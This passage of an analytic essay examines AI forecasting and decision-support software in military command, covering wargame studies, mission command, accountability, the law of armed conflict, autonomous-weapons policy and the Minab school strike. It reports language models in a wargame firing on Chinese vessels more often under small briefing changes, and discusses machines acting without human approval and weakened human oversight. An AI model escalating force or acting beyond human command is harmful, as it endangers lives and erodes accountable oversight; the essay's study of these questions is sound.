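Small changes to the instructions affected the models' choices. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often and made the other two models less likely to choose some of the options for holding fire. When Lamparth and colleagues had the models simulate a team's discussion, the players agreed with one another to a "farcical" degree. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

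Both the experts and the models responded differently depending on whether the briefing described China as seeking to escalate or to preserve the status quo. That description was in effect a forecast of intent. If a headquarters used one model to forecast what the enemy wants and another to recommend a response, an error in the forecast could cause an error in the recommendation.

The game could not show a spiral, however, because the players' choices in the first move had no effect on the second and no opposing team reacted to them. To test the brigade's problem, researchers would need an opponent who could see the reserve battalion arrive and decide what it meant. They would also have to play the same scenarios without the warning to find out how many of the attacks would have happened anyway.

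## Does prediction strengthen or weaken the tradition of human-centred command?

Suppose a captain commands a company of about 120 soldiers on the brigade's stretch of river. One evening the brigade's software gives a 2 per cent chance of an attack on the captain's sector that night and a 40 per cent chance of one on the next sector downstream. The brigade commander orders the company to move downstream at 10 p.m. At 9.45 the captain sees soldiers on the far bank carrying boats to the water.

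Armies and navies had rules for this kind of decision long before they had forecasting software. The rules follow from ideas about the commander's role. In all of them, a person commands, but they differ on which person should decide and how much that person needs to know.

### Clausewitz on acting with too little information

The Prussian general Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that three-quarters of the things on which action in war depends are hidden in uncertainty. Commanders therefore need coup d'œil (French for "glance"), the ability to quickly see a truth that most people would miss or find only after long study. They also need resolution, the courage to take responsibility for acting on what they see, which Clausewitz thought many clever people lacked. He also noticed that some officers who were decisive in junior ranks became timid in senior ones, where they could see the dangers of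 a wrong decision.

Software can provide some of a commander's coup d'œil. RAID, for instance, identified demoralised enemy teams sooner than the human staff did. But software can't supply resolution, because a program has nothing to lose by being wrong.

More information may make it harder for a commander to stay resolute. Clausewitz observed that a commander's uncertainty can grow along with knowledge, because news arrives piece by piece, and each piece may cause hesitation without being enough to change the plan. An hourly forecast can have the same effect. If the brigade sends out its reserve battalion only while the probability of attack exceeds 5 per cent, and the forecast runs 4, 6, 4, 7 and 4 per cent, the battalion will set out twice and turn back twice. The commander could decide beforehand to send it above 5 per cent and recall it only below 2, but would then have to keep to that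 decision as the forecast changed.

### Prussian mission command and its American version

Mission command grew out of the reforms that followed Napoleon's victory over the Prussian army at Jena. According to the U.S. Army, the reformers realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff, and would respond better if they could decide for themselves. Under the resulting German system, called *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics, a superior set the goal, the time limit and the resources, and the subordinate chose the method.

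Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, promoted the idea, which entered German regulations in 1888. He thought that a commander who kept intervening made subordinates less effective and took on more tasks than one person could finish. According to an old rule quoted in Small Wars Journal, the higher the authority, the shorter and more general its orders should be.

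The U.S. Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Disciplined initiative means following the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then acting to achieve what the commander wanted. The Army says subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to do this. They must weigh the benefit against the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and call their commander first if they have time. If they can't get through, or an opportunity is about to disappear, they must depart from their orders. When unsure whether to call or act, they should act, provided they stay within the commander's intent.

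In July 1943, high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers over Sicily. Small groups attacked whatever enemy forces they could find, and the most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure. An army that fights this way is hard to forecast because its movements no longer follow a plan.

The Army calls for tighter control when several units have to work in close sequence, such as during river crossings. A captain may also have less freedom in practice than the manual suggests. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, said that "many in our Army find the idea of Mission Command confusing or insincere", according to the US Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*.

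### Command by veto at sea

Naval captains once practised something like mission command because their superiors could not reach them. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, gives the example of Captain Arthur Phillip, who led a fleet with orders to found a British colony at Botany Bay. When he arrived in 1788, he judged Sydney Cove a better site and put the colony there. He had little or no communication with his superiors for several years.

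Radar, aircraft and guided weapons later gave captains more information than they could take in from the bridge, and less time to use it. During the Second World War the U.S. Navy began bringing reports together in a Combat Information Centre. Captains let trained warfare officers make some decisions, usually about weapons. Under command by veto, which the U.S. Navy calls command by negation, the officer announces an intention and carries it out unless the captain objects. This saves seconds that a ship may need to avoid a torpedo.

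Captains generally delegate defensive or routine actions with planned responses, but they stay accountable for everything the officer in charge of those actions does. Offensive action is seldom as urgent, and only the captain may launch strike weapons such as Tomahawk cruise missiles. Mission command can work when the superior is out of contact, but command by veto requires a superior who is following events closely enough to object in time.

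The brigade could use command by veto for some responses to forecasts. If the probability of attack passed 5 per cent, the watch officer could tell the reserve battalion to pack and refuel unless the commander objected. That order is defensive, planned in advance and easy to cancel. The method would be a bad way to authorise a strike on the enemy's trucks. It would also fail if the watch officer announced a new intention every few minutes, because the commander could not think about each one.

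### Command as an expression of human will

The Canadian defence scientists Pigeau and McCann (2002), in *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control*, define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission". They define control as the structures and processes that commanders devise to enable command and manage risk, including standing procedures, rules of engagement and the chain of command.

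By this definition, a platoon commander who passes on an order unchanged is only controlling, while a soldier cut off from everyone else can still command. A brigade commander who chooses 5 per cent as the threshold for moving the reserve is commanding, but moving it every time the prediction passes that threshold is control, which software could do.

Pigeau and McCann assess a person's capability for command by competency, authority and responsibility. Competency includes intellect, physical ability, emotional toughness and skill with people. Authority comes partly from law and partly from the respect a person has earned. Responsibility means being willing to answer for the use of that authority and feeling an obligation to the mission. The three should increase together. Pigeau and McCann call command "dangerous" when people have authority but won't accept responsibility, and "ineffectual"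 when people accept responsibility without enough authority, as General Roméo Dallaire did in Rwanda.

Pigeau and McCann warn that automation could cause both problems at once. If the brigade's software could order the reserve to move, it would have authority but couldn't accept responsibility. The commander would still have to answer for the move but would have less control over it.

They assume that "only humans command", and make this true by including the word "human" in their definition of command. They defend the assumption partly by arguing that only people can think flexibly enough to solve unexpected operational problems. That argument looks weaker now that the best system in DASH 3 has produced workable plans about twice as often as people did. Their point about responsibility is stronger because it doesn't depend on how good the software is.

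### Do shared forecasts free subordinates or tie them down?

Supporters of shared forecasts argue that subordinates who can see what their commander expects don't have to wait for orders. In the earlier example, the brigade has a 15 per cent chance of an attack at some point in the next 24 hours, and an undefended attack costs 20 units. If the reserve battalion's commander sees the forecast directly and starts preparing two hours before the order arrives, the battalion reaches the river two hours sooner. The saving is

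0.15 × (2 ÷ 24) × 20 = 0.25 units

or a quarter of the loss that moving the battalion causes. The gain would be larger if orders had to pass through several headquarters, each of which spent an hour on them.

Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026), in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, offer some historical support. They studied American units of battalion size and below from 1989 to 1993, when satellite navigation, night-vision equipment, better radios and JSTARS, an airborne radar, came into use. Equipment used by small units mostly supported mission command, but technology that worked across the wider network was associated with reduced trust between levels of command. JSTARS gave senior commanders a nearly live view of the enemy, and better radios made them expect quick answers from the units below them.

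Berntsen and colleagues reached these findings by scoring selected doctrines, technologies and operations as −1, 0 or +1 for their effect on mission command and adding up the scores. The result depends on what they selected and how they interpreted it, so it works better as an organised interpretation of the period than as a measurement.

The opposing argument is that a senior officer who can see everything will try to direct everything. Pigeau and McCann cite the historian Martin van Creveld's account of Vietnam, where a company commander in a firefight might have the battalion commander circling overhead in a helicopter, with the brigade commander above him and the division commander higher still. The naval article describes a milder version. Since about the 1980s, headquarters ashore have increasingly had a fuller picture than the ships they direct, so they take a larger part in decisions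 at sea.

Forecasts could push this further than live video does. The old argument for trusting the person on the spot was that they knew more. A captain can still see the far bank better than anyone at brigade headquarters, but the brigade's forecast may draw on intercepted signals and reports from 40 sectors, which the captain may not be cleared to see. That makes it much harder for the captain to argue with an order justified by "the model puts your sector at 2 per cent" than with one justified by "we can't see anything in front of you".

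Faster communication has weakened a second reason for delegating. In 1905 the U.S. Army told officers to avoid detailed instructions when orders would take a long time to arrive, because the situation might change before they arrived. A modern headquarters can send new instructions in seconds.

Some centralisation is sensible, though. If three companies all see the 40 per cent forecast for the downstream sector and all use their initiative to go and help, they leave the rest of the river empty. Only the brigade is responsible for the whole line, so only the brigade can decide which company should move. When companies share a forecast, the brigade therefore needs to give an order that divides the response between them.

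American doctrine suggests a better division of work. The higher the headquarters, the more time its commander should spend on future operations, leaving the details of the current fight to subordinates. Forecasts are most useful for future operations. A brigade commander could use them to decide where the reserve should be tomorrow, while captains handled the immediate fighting.

None of this evidence involves forecasts, so it can't show whether forecasts centralise command. Culture probably matters as much as technology. The same kind of system might loosen control in one force and tighten it in another. Project Ploughshares suggests Russia's Svod could loosen it. ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025), an Australian report on AI and decisions to go to war, also leaves open whether changes to chains of command will make decisions better or worse.

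### Do officers lose judgement they no longer practise?

Commanders might keep all their formal powers and still gradually become worse at using them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that coup d'œil develops through education, experience and repeated practice at making independent judgements. If software combines scattered reports for officers, they get less of that practice. Today's colonels learned without such software and may notice little difference, so the loss would appear later, when today's lieutenants become colonels.

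Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* makes a similar case about language models. To work out a decision from doctrine, an officer has to reconstruct the situation, and comes to understand the decision that way. If the officer is given a yes or no instead, they can approve it without that understanding.

Relying on forecasting software could plausibly weaken officers' own judgement, but there is little evidence that it does. Experiments on automation bias measure errors made during the experiment, not whether people's judgement declines over the years. Britain's Intelligent Ship trials were also too short to show a lasting loss of skill. A good test would follow two groups of young officers for several years, one with forecasting software and one without, and then give both groups problems to solve unaided.

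Software could also give officers far more practice than they get now. Few officers fight in more than one or two wars, and they seldom find out whether their estimate of the enemy was right. An officer who wrote down an estimate every working day before opening the software's forecast, and later compared both with what happened, could learn from more than 200 estimates a year. A program that plays the enemy in simulated battles could give a lieutenant many chances to be surprised. Judgement will probably improve or decay depending on whether officers have to think before they see the forecast.

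Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to enforce this kind of effort through "narrative audits", in which commanders record their reasoning so that they can be held accountable for it. A headquarters under attack wouldn't have time for these audits, but they would suit exercises well.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also warn of "delegated infopolitik", in which designers build political and ethical choices into software where commanders can't see them. The brigade's 5 per cent threshold for moving the reserve contains such a choice, because it depends on how somebody weighed soldiers' lives against fatigue and fuel. Paper doctrine and staff routines also contain hidden choices, and a number in a settings file is easier to find and change than a habit, provided the commander knows the number exists.

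### Smaller staffs or wider teams?

Staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the information alone. On the machine-centred view, if software can absorb it, headquarters may need fewer people. Richards and Arrington (2026) defend a moderate version of this view in *The Machine Staff*. They would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, such as the officers who merge intelligence reports and update each section's running estimate, but leave largely intact the part that coordinates the information and answers for it. A smaller headquarters could disperse more easily and would give off fewer radio signals for an enemy to find.

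In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and operational systems. It turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, but people still select the targets.

Richards and Arrington's main evidence is DASH 3, and they note that its best result came from a single vendor's system. The vendor had standardised the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material before giving the software the problem, so people had already done some of the staff's work before the test began. The test shows that software can plan quickly from clean data, but it doesn't show how many staff officers a brigade could do without when reports arrive late, garbled or in different formats.

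A smaller staff also has less spare capacity. An intelligence section of ten can work through the night after losing two officers, but a section of three probably can't. Richards and Arrington acknowledge that a small staff may not cope if it loses its network or a section chief during a crisis, and they propose testing new staff designs at one headquarters. The trial would be most useful if the organisers cut the network halfway through and sent some of the staff home.

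The officers who merge reports and update estimates are often junior, and some of them will command brigades in 15 years. A headquarters that gives this work to software saves salaries now, but if Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are right about practice, it may have to find another way to train its future commanders.

In *Trust in AI*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill argue that more human oversight of the technology won't by itself prevent misuse, because trust also depends on training, culture and the way a headquarters makes decisions. In their view, future commanders would lead teams drawn from the military, government and civilian life, and would know enough about their software to work with it and challenge it. They compare this kind of command to a flock of starlings turning together, and contrast it with the "genius of the individual 'kingfisher'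 leader".

The experience of the American XVIII Airborne Corps offers some support for wider teams. Its soldiers improved Maven by working with developers, which one commander, however gifted at tactics, could hardly have done alone. But the U.S. Army insists that one person hold command so that somebody answers for the result. A wide team can produce a better estimate of what will happen at the river, but one officer still has to order the company to move.

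### Should people control the software or command it?

Much of the debate about military AI uses the phrase "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues find four elements common to its many definitions: operators have training and clear information, they have the means and the time to intervene, the system is predictable and reliable, and somebody is accountable for it from design to retirement. Hepworth and colleagues think such control requires too much supervision in war, where an enemy can jam the link between operator and machine, and where waiting for a person gives up the machine's speed.

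They propose "meaningful human command" instead. A commander would give a machine an intent and limits, as commanders do with people under mission command, and the machine would choose the method. In their fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report if any change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without hearing from the commander, who approves once the news arrives.

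Hepworth and colleagues assess six principles of mission command and conclude that machines can meet all but mutual trust. They add that machines can exercise initiative only within set limits and share understanding only in a functional sense. The story can't support that conclusion, because its writers decided that the detour would work. If the vehicle had driven into an ambush, the commander's approval would have come just as late. Pigeau and McCann would also object that the vehicle had authority without responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues answer that responsibility always traces back to the people who decided to deploy the machine.

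Their proposal fits forecasting software awkwardly, because a forecasting program has no mission to carry out and is more like a member of the intelligence staff than a subordinate unit. An earlier use of the same phrase fits better. In 2023 the researcher S. K. Devitt proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions that patients leave about their future medical care. A brigade commander who approved the software's questions and alert thresholds in advance would in effect be writing such a directive for forecasts.

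### May the captain stay at the river?

The captain at the river has 15 minutes. The forecast of 2 per cent may have been sound when the software produced it, but it didn't take the boats into account. How much the captain should adjust the forecast because of the boats depends on how the enemy uses feints.

Suppose the enemy will attack the captain's sector, the sector downstream, or neither. Suppose also that boats appear opposite the captain before half of all attacks on the captain's sector, and on 1 per cent of nights when no attack is coming in either sector. The table applies Bayes' rule to an enemy that almost never stages a feint opposite the captain before attacking downstream, and to one that does so before 20 per cent of downstream attacks.

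| | Before the boats | Feints are rare (1 per cent) | Feints are common (20 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the captain's sector | 2 per cent | 51 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Attack downstream | 40 per cent | 20 per cent | 84 per cent |
| No attack | 58 per cent | 29 per cent | 6 per cent |

The company should probably stay if feints are rare, but if they are common, the boats are a reason to leave sooner. The captain can see the boats but may know nothing about the enemy's feints, while the brigade may know about the feints but not the boats. Each needs the other's information to decide well, so the captain should call the brigade.

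The traditions differ over what the captain may do next, especially if the radio is dead.

| Tradition | If the captain can reach the brigade | If the radio is dead |
|---|---|---|
| Clausewitz | Gives no rule about permission; somebody must judge quickly and accept the consequences | The captain has to supply both the judgement and the resolution |
| Mission command | Report the boats and recommend staying; the brigade commander can still insist on the move | Stay if that serves the commander's intent |
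| Command by veto | Announce the intention and stay unless the brigade objects, if it has delegated this decision | Nobody can veto, so the method no longer applies, though the company may defend itself |
| Pigeau and McCann | Adapting the order is command; repeating it unchanged is control | The captain can still command, but must accept responsibility for the sector downstream too |

Mission command and command by veto are closer in this respect than their histories suggest. The U.S. Army wants subordinates, wherever possible, to report what they intend to do and then do it unless their commander refuses permission. This is nearly the same as command by veto, the naval method, and it would suit the captain well for the next 15 minutes.

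If the captain's radio is dead, whether to stay or move under mission command depends on what the brigade commander wrote that afternoon. If the intent was to keep the enemy from crossing anywhere, the captain has good grounds to stay. If it was to defeat the main attack, which the brigade expects downstream, staying could leave the brigade 120 soldiers short in the decisive fight. If the order said only "move downstream at 10 p.m.", the captain has no stated purpose to use in deciding whether to stay.

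The brigade could have helped by putting the forecast's reasoning into the order. It could have written, "We expect the main attack downstream. The enemy has used boats as a feint twice this month. Stay if you see more than a company preparing to cross." A captain who read that could count the soldiers on the far bank and decide without a radio.

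## Who is responsible for a decision based on a prediction?

Suppose the captain obeyed the order and moved the company downstream at 10 p.m., and the enemy then crossed where the company had been. The brigade commander had ordered the move because the software put the chance of an attack there at 2 per cent. Even if the software works perfectly, an attack follows 2 per cent of such forecasts, so the attack alone doesn't prove that anybody was at fault.

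The commander answers for the order, but other people influenced it. An inquiry could reasonably ask each of them something different.

| Who | What they control | What an inquiry could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | The order and its purpose | Was the move reasonable on what the commander knew? |
| Intelligence staff | What reaches the commander | Did they explain how few past attacks the forecast was based on? |
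| Whoever set the alert thresholds | Which forecasts people see | Did the commander approve the settings? |
| Developers | The model and its testing | Did they disclose where it performs badly? |
| The state | Purchasing, training and rules | Did it test the software and train the staff before using it in war? |

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) says that when an attack harms civilians, legal responsibility stays with people and states whether or not they used AI. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody can show which soldier made the mistake. Individuals are usually guilty of a war crime only if they acted with intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake seldom counts. Commanders can also be guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and did nothing. A state could therefore be responsible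 for a strike based on bad data even if no individual is guilty.

A court has already judged a commander who acted on a wrong forecast. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic expected Soviet forces to pursue his retreating army through northern Norway, and had his troops destroy homes and shelter across the region, but the pursuit never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes in 1948 but acquitted him on this charge, because the situation as he saw it could honestly have led him to think the destruction was necessary. The same principle could count against a commander with forecasting software. If the software showed a 15 per cent chance of attack, the commander can't easily claim later that an attack had seemed certain.

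### What does a final approval prove?

An approval shows who authorised an action, but not what that person considered. Project Ploughshares cites reports from Gaza that some approvals took as little as 20 seconds and amounted to confirming that the target was male. Kahn and colleagues doubt similar reports about Lavender.

American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as they could process before Maven, according to Just Security. A cell of 20 people working 12 hours each that day would have had about 14 minutes of combined work per target. But the pace alone doesn't prove that the checks were hasty, because staffs choose many fixed targets long before a war.

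On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Oliverio reports that they warned that people have less time to intervene as AI does more to identify and recommend targets. The official hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from organisations including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment.

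The Pentagon presents the same speed as an achievement. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that AI had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Both sides could be right. Analysts who spent three hours checking a target during a two-week process could still spend three hours on it in a one-day process. That depends on whether the command uses the saved time to check targets or to attack more of them.

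Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) discusses a House bill that would require the Pentagon to identify who authorises, supervises and can stop any use of force involving AI. The article argues that responsibility can't be reduced to "who clicks last". Just Security similarly questions whether people have meaningful control if they approve only the final output and never examine the data and assumptions behind it.

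The questions a commander asked and the changes they made are better evidence of judgement than a signature. The share of recommendations a reviewer rejects is a poor measure of judgement, because a careful reviewer would approve nearly all the recommendations from good software. Exercises could test reviewers more directly by including recommendations with known faults and counting how many the reviewers catch.

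### What the law requires before an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. The United States hasn't joined it but accepts the basic principles as binding. Before an attack, a commander has to apply three of them:

- **Distinction:** attack only enemy fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** don't attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
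- **Precautions:** do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong.

These rules cover acts of violence against the enemy. Moving the reserve battalion isn't one, so the commander can move it in response to a 15 per cent warning without applying these tests.

In a war, the enemy army's bridging trucks are lawful targets because they are military equipment, whether or not the enemy plans to cross. Distinction therefore depends on whether the vehicles are bridging trucks, which the 15 per cent forecast doesn't help to establish. A prediction also can't make a civilian a lawful target, because civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If a model gives a farmer a 90 per cent chance of joining in next week, that doesn't make it lawful to attack the farmer today.

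The law is more open to predictions about objects. An object can become a military objective because of its "purpose", which lawyers take to mean its intended future use. If the enemy plans to carry troops on a civilian ferry, the ferry may be a lawful target before any soldier boards it. An intercepted order to seize the ferry would be good evidence of this. A model's finding that armies in this position often seize ferries would be much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show what this army has decided. The protocol also requires commanders to presume, when in doubt, that a school or house isn't in military use.

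Forecasts matter most to proportionality, where a commander already weighs predicted civilian harm against predicted military advantage. Suppose that destroying a bridge would save 40 soldiers if the enemy attacked, but would also cut off the road to a hospital. If the chance of attack is 15 per cent, the expected saving is six soldiers. The law doesn't prescribe this arithmetic or set a minimum probability, but a commander who counted all 40 would be overstating the advantage.

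An early forecast can also make more precautions feasible. A brigade with several hours' notice may have time to take new photographs or warn the people who live near the bridge.

Whether a state may use force at all is a separate question. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Governments and lawyers disagree about whether this includes an attack that is about to happen, and those who think it does disagree about how close the attack must be. Even those with more permissive views generally look for evidence that the enemy is committed to attacking, so a 15 per cent forecast would probably not be enough. If the brigade wanted to strike the trucks during a ceasefire, its government would have to answer this question first. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions would apply to the strike whatever the answer.

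### Do the rules on autonomous weapons cover forecasts?

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, points out that the directive leaves this phrase undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

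Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They seem to be right, since the House Armed Services Committee wants to amend the directive to cover such software. The brigade's forecasting program doesn't select or attack anything, so it falls outside the directive too.

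The Pentagon may also have weakened its existing policy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says a January 2026 memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. But in June, Americans for Responsible Innovation still quoted the requirement as part of the Pentagon's directive, so the memo may not have changed the directive itself.

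The House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. This includes software for operational planning, so it would probably cover a forecast that leads a brigade to move its reserve. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension a "big change". The Senate's more detailed version would require commanders to be able to supervise and stop the use of force, and would set up a record of AI failures. But it covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, so a forecast of an enemy attack might fall outside it.

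These were proposals in the summer of 2026, and Congress normally passes the final defence bill in December or January. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described final passage of the Senate rules as uncertain.

British and NATO policies are less specific than Directive 3000.09 but broader, so they cover forecasting software, which the directive doesn't. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy applies principles such as human responsibility and reliability to all its uses of AI, and a 2024 directive, JSP 936, adds more detailed requirements. NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, commits members to accountability and traceability. None of these documents specifies how long a commander needs to consider a forecast.

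Experts at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have spent years discussing what a new international agreement should contain. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the draft discussed in September combined prohibitions with regulations and emphasised the human role in using force. Hepworth and colleagues note that the experts now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That idea could influence policy on decision support, but any agreement is unlikely to cover a program that only forecasts attacks, because the talks are about weapons.

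Separate UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 covered military AI more generally. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch's briefing for those meetings, describes them as informal. They are better suited to discussing decision support, but they are much further from producing rules.

### What investigators found about Minab

On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children, according to a letter from senators that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published in July. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported that an initial military inquiry found American forces were likely responsible.

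By early July the Pentagon had not formally released any findings, according to AP (2026). Two weeks later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence. Most public information about the cause therefore comes from officials speaking to journalists.

These accounts point mainly to old data. The building had once been part of a military base. According to a legal analysis on Just Security, it gained a fence and three public entrances between 2013 and 2016, and later had blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used that label without checking it against current images.

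An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, which relayed an American press report. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

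CCTV reports that investigators also listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) had earlier quoted sources who blamed human intelligence work. Albergotti thought AI could have prevented the strike by examining satellite images more closely or searching the internet. The two accounts are compatible, since people could have missed the error while some of them assumed the software would catch it.

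None of these accounts establishes that AI chose the school as a target or misidentified the building, and none mentions a forecast of Iranian action. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this doesn't show that the school was one of them. The finding of over-reliance on AI concerns what some staff expected of the software, and the public learned of it through press reports.

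Even so, the case shows how a task can end up being nobody's responsibility. The analyst had recorded the change, some staff thought Maven would flag it, and Palantir considered the data someone else's job. The same could happen in a brigade if nobody is assigned to check that the information behind a forecast is current.

### Would records and independent checks help?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI recommendations. They also want people to review every AI-generated target at each stage, and logs that investigators can read. Several Senate bills contain similar requirements, but Just Security found that the bills give little guidance on what information to keep.

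A useful record of a forecast would include the probability, the age of the data, the model version, the alert threshold and who approved that threshold. It would also include what the commander decided, why, and what happened next. Software can save most of this automatically. With 960 forecasts a day, commanders could limit their written reasons to the few that led to an alert. The records would also help the staff work out whether its responses were deterring attacks, so a duty to keep them is worth adopting even if there is never an inquiry.

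Saving the inputs and the model lets investigators run a forecast again and see which reports affected it. A language model's written explanation isn't a sufficient record, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Records could also make commanders too cautious. If ignoring a 15 per cent warning looks bad after an attack, commanders may respond to every alert to avoid blame. Investigators would have to judge the decision on what the commander knew at the time, as the Nuremberg tribunal did with Rendulic.

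Independent checks take more people. If each of 1,000 targets went through five stages with ten minutes of review at each, the work would take about 833 hours, or one 12-hour shift for roughly 70 people. A large command could manage that, but a targeting cell of 20 couldn't. The reviewers would also need different sources. At Minab, a second officer who read the same outdated label would probably have approved the target too.

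It therefore makes sense to concentrate people's attention on the riskiest decisions. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes mandatory human checkpoints when a decision could escalate a conflict, with deeper human involvement when risks are high and more machine autonomy when time is short. It doesn't resolve what should happen when a decision is both risky and urgent, such as whether to strike the bridging trucks during a ceasefire. A better guide is how easily the brigade can reverse an action. A strike can't be undone, so it would wait for the commander and the government even if the battalion had already started to pack.

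The main objection to all these duties is that delay also leads to deaths. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for policy attention to AI weapons but accepts that the case for them is serious, partly because AI handles information faster than any human team. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, who supports congressional oversight, warned in *Air & Space Forces Magazine* against constraining AI unnecessarily.

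How much a delay matters depends on the decision. On the 15 per cent forecast, getting the reserve battalion to the river two hours sooner saved 0.25 units, so a ten-minute check loses about 0.02 units. A needless move wastes 1 unit, so the check is worthwhile if it has more than about a 2 per cent chance of preventing one, provided it doesn't also stop necessary moves. A six-hour review would lose 0.75 units, nearly as much as a needless move. Even a ten-minute check would take far too long against an incoming missile, so commanders have to approve the defensive response in advance.

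The objection is much weaker for fixed targets. The coloured walls and football pitch at Minab were visible in commercial satellite images from 2018, so somebody could have checked the building at any time in the seven years before the war without delaying a strike.
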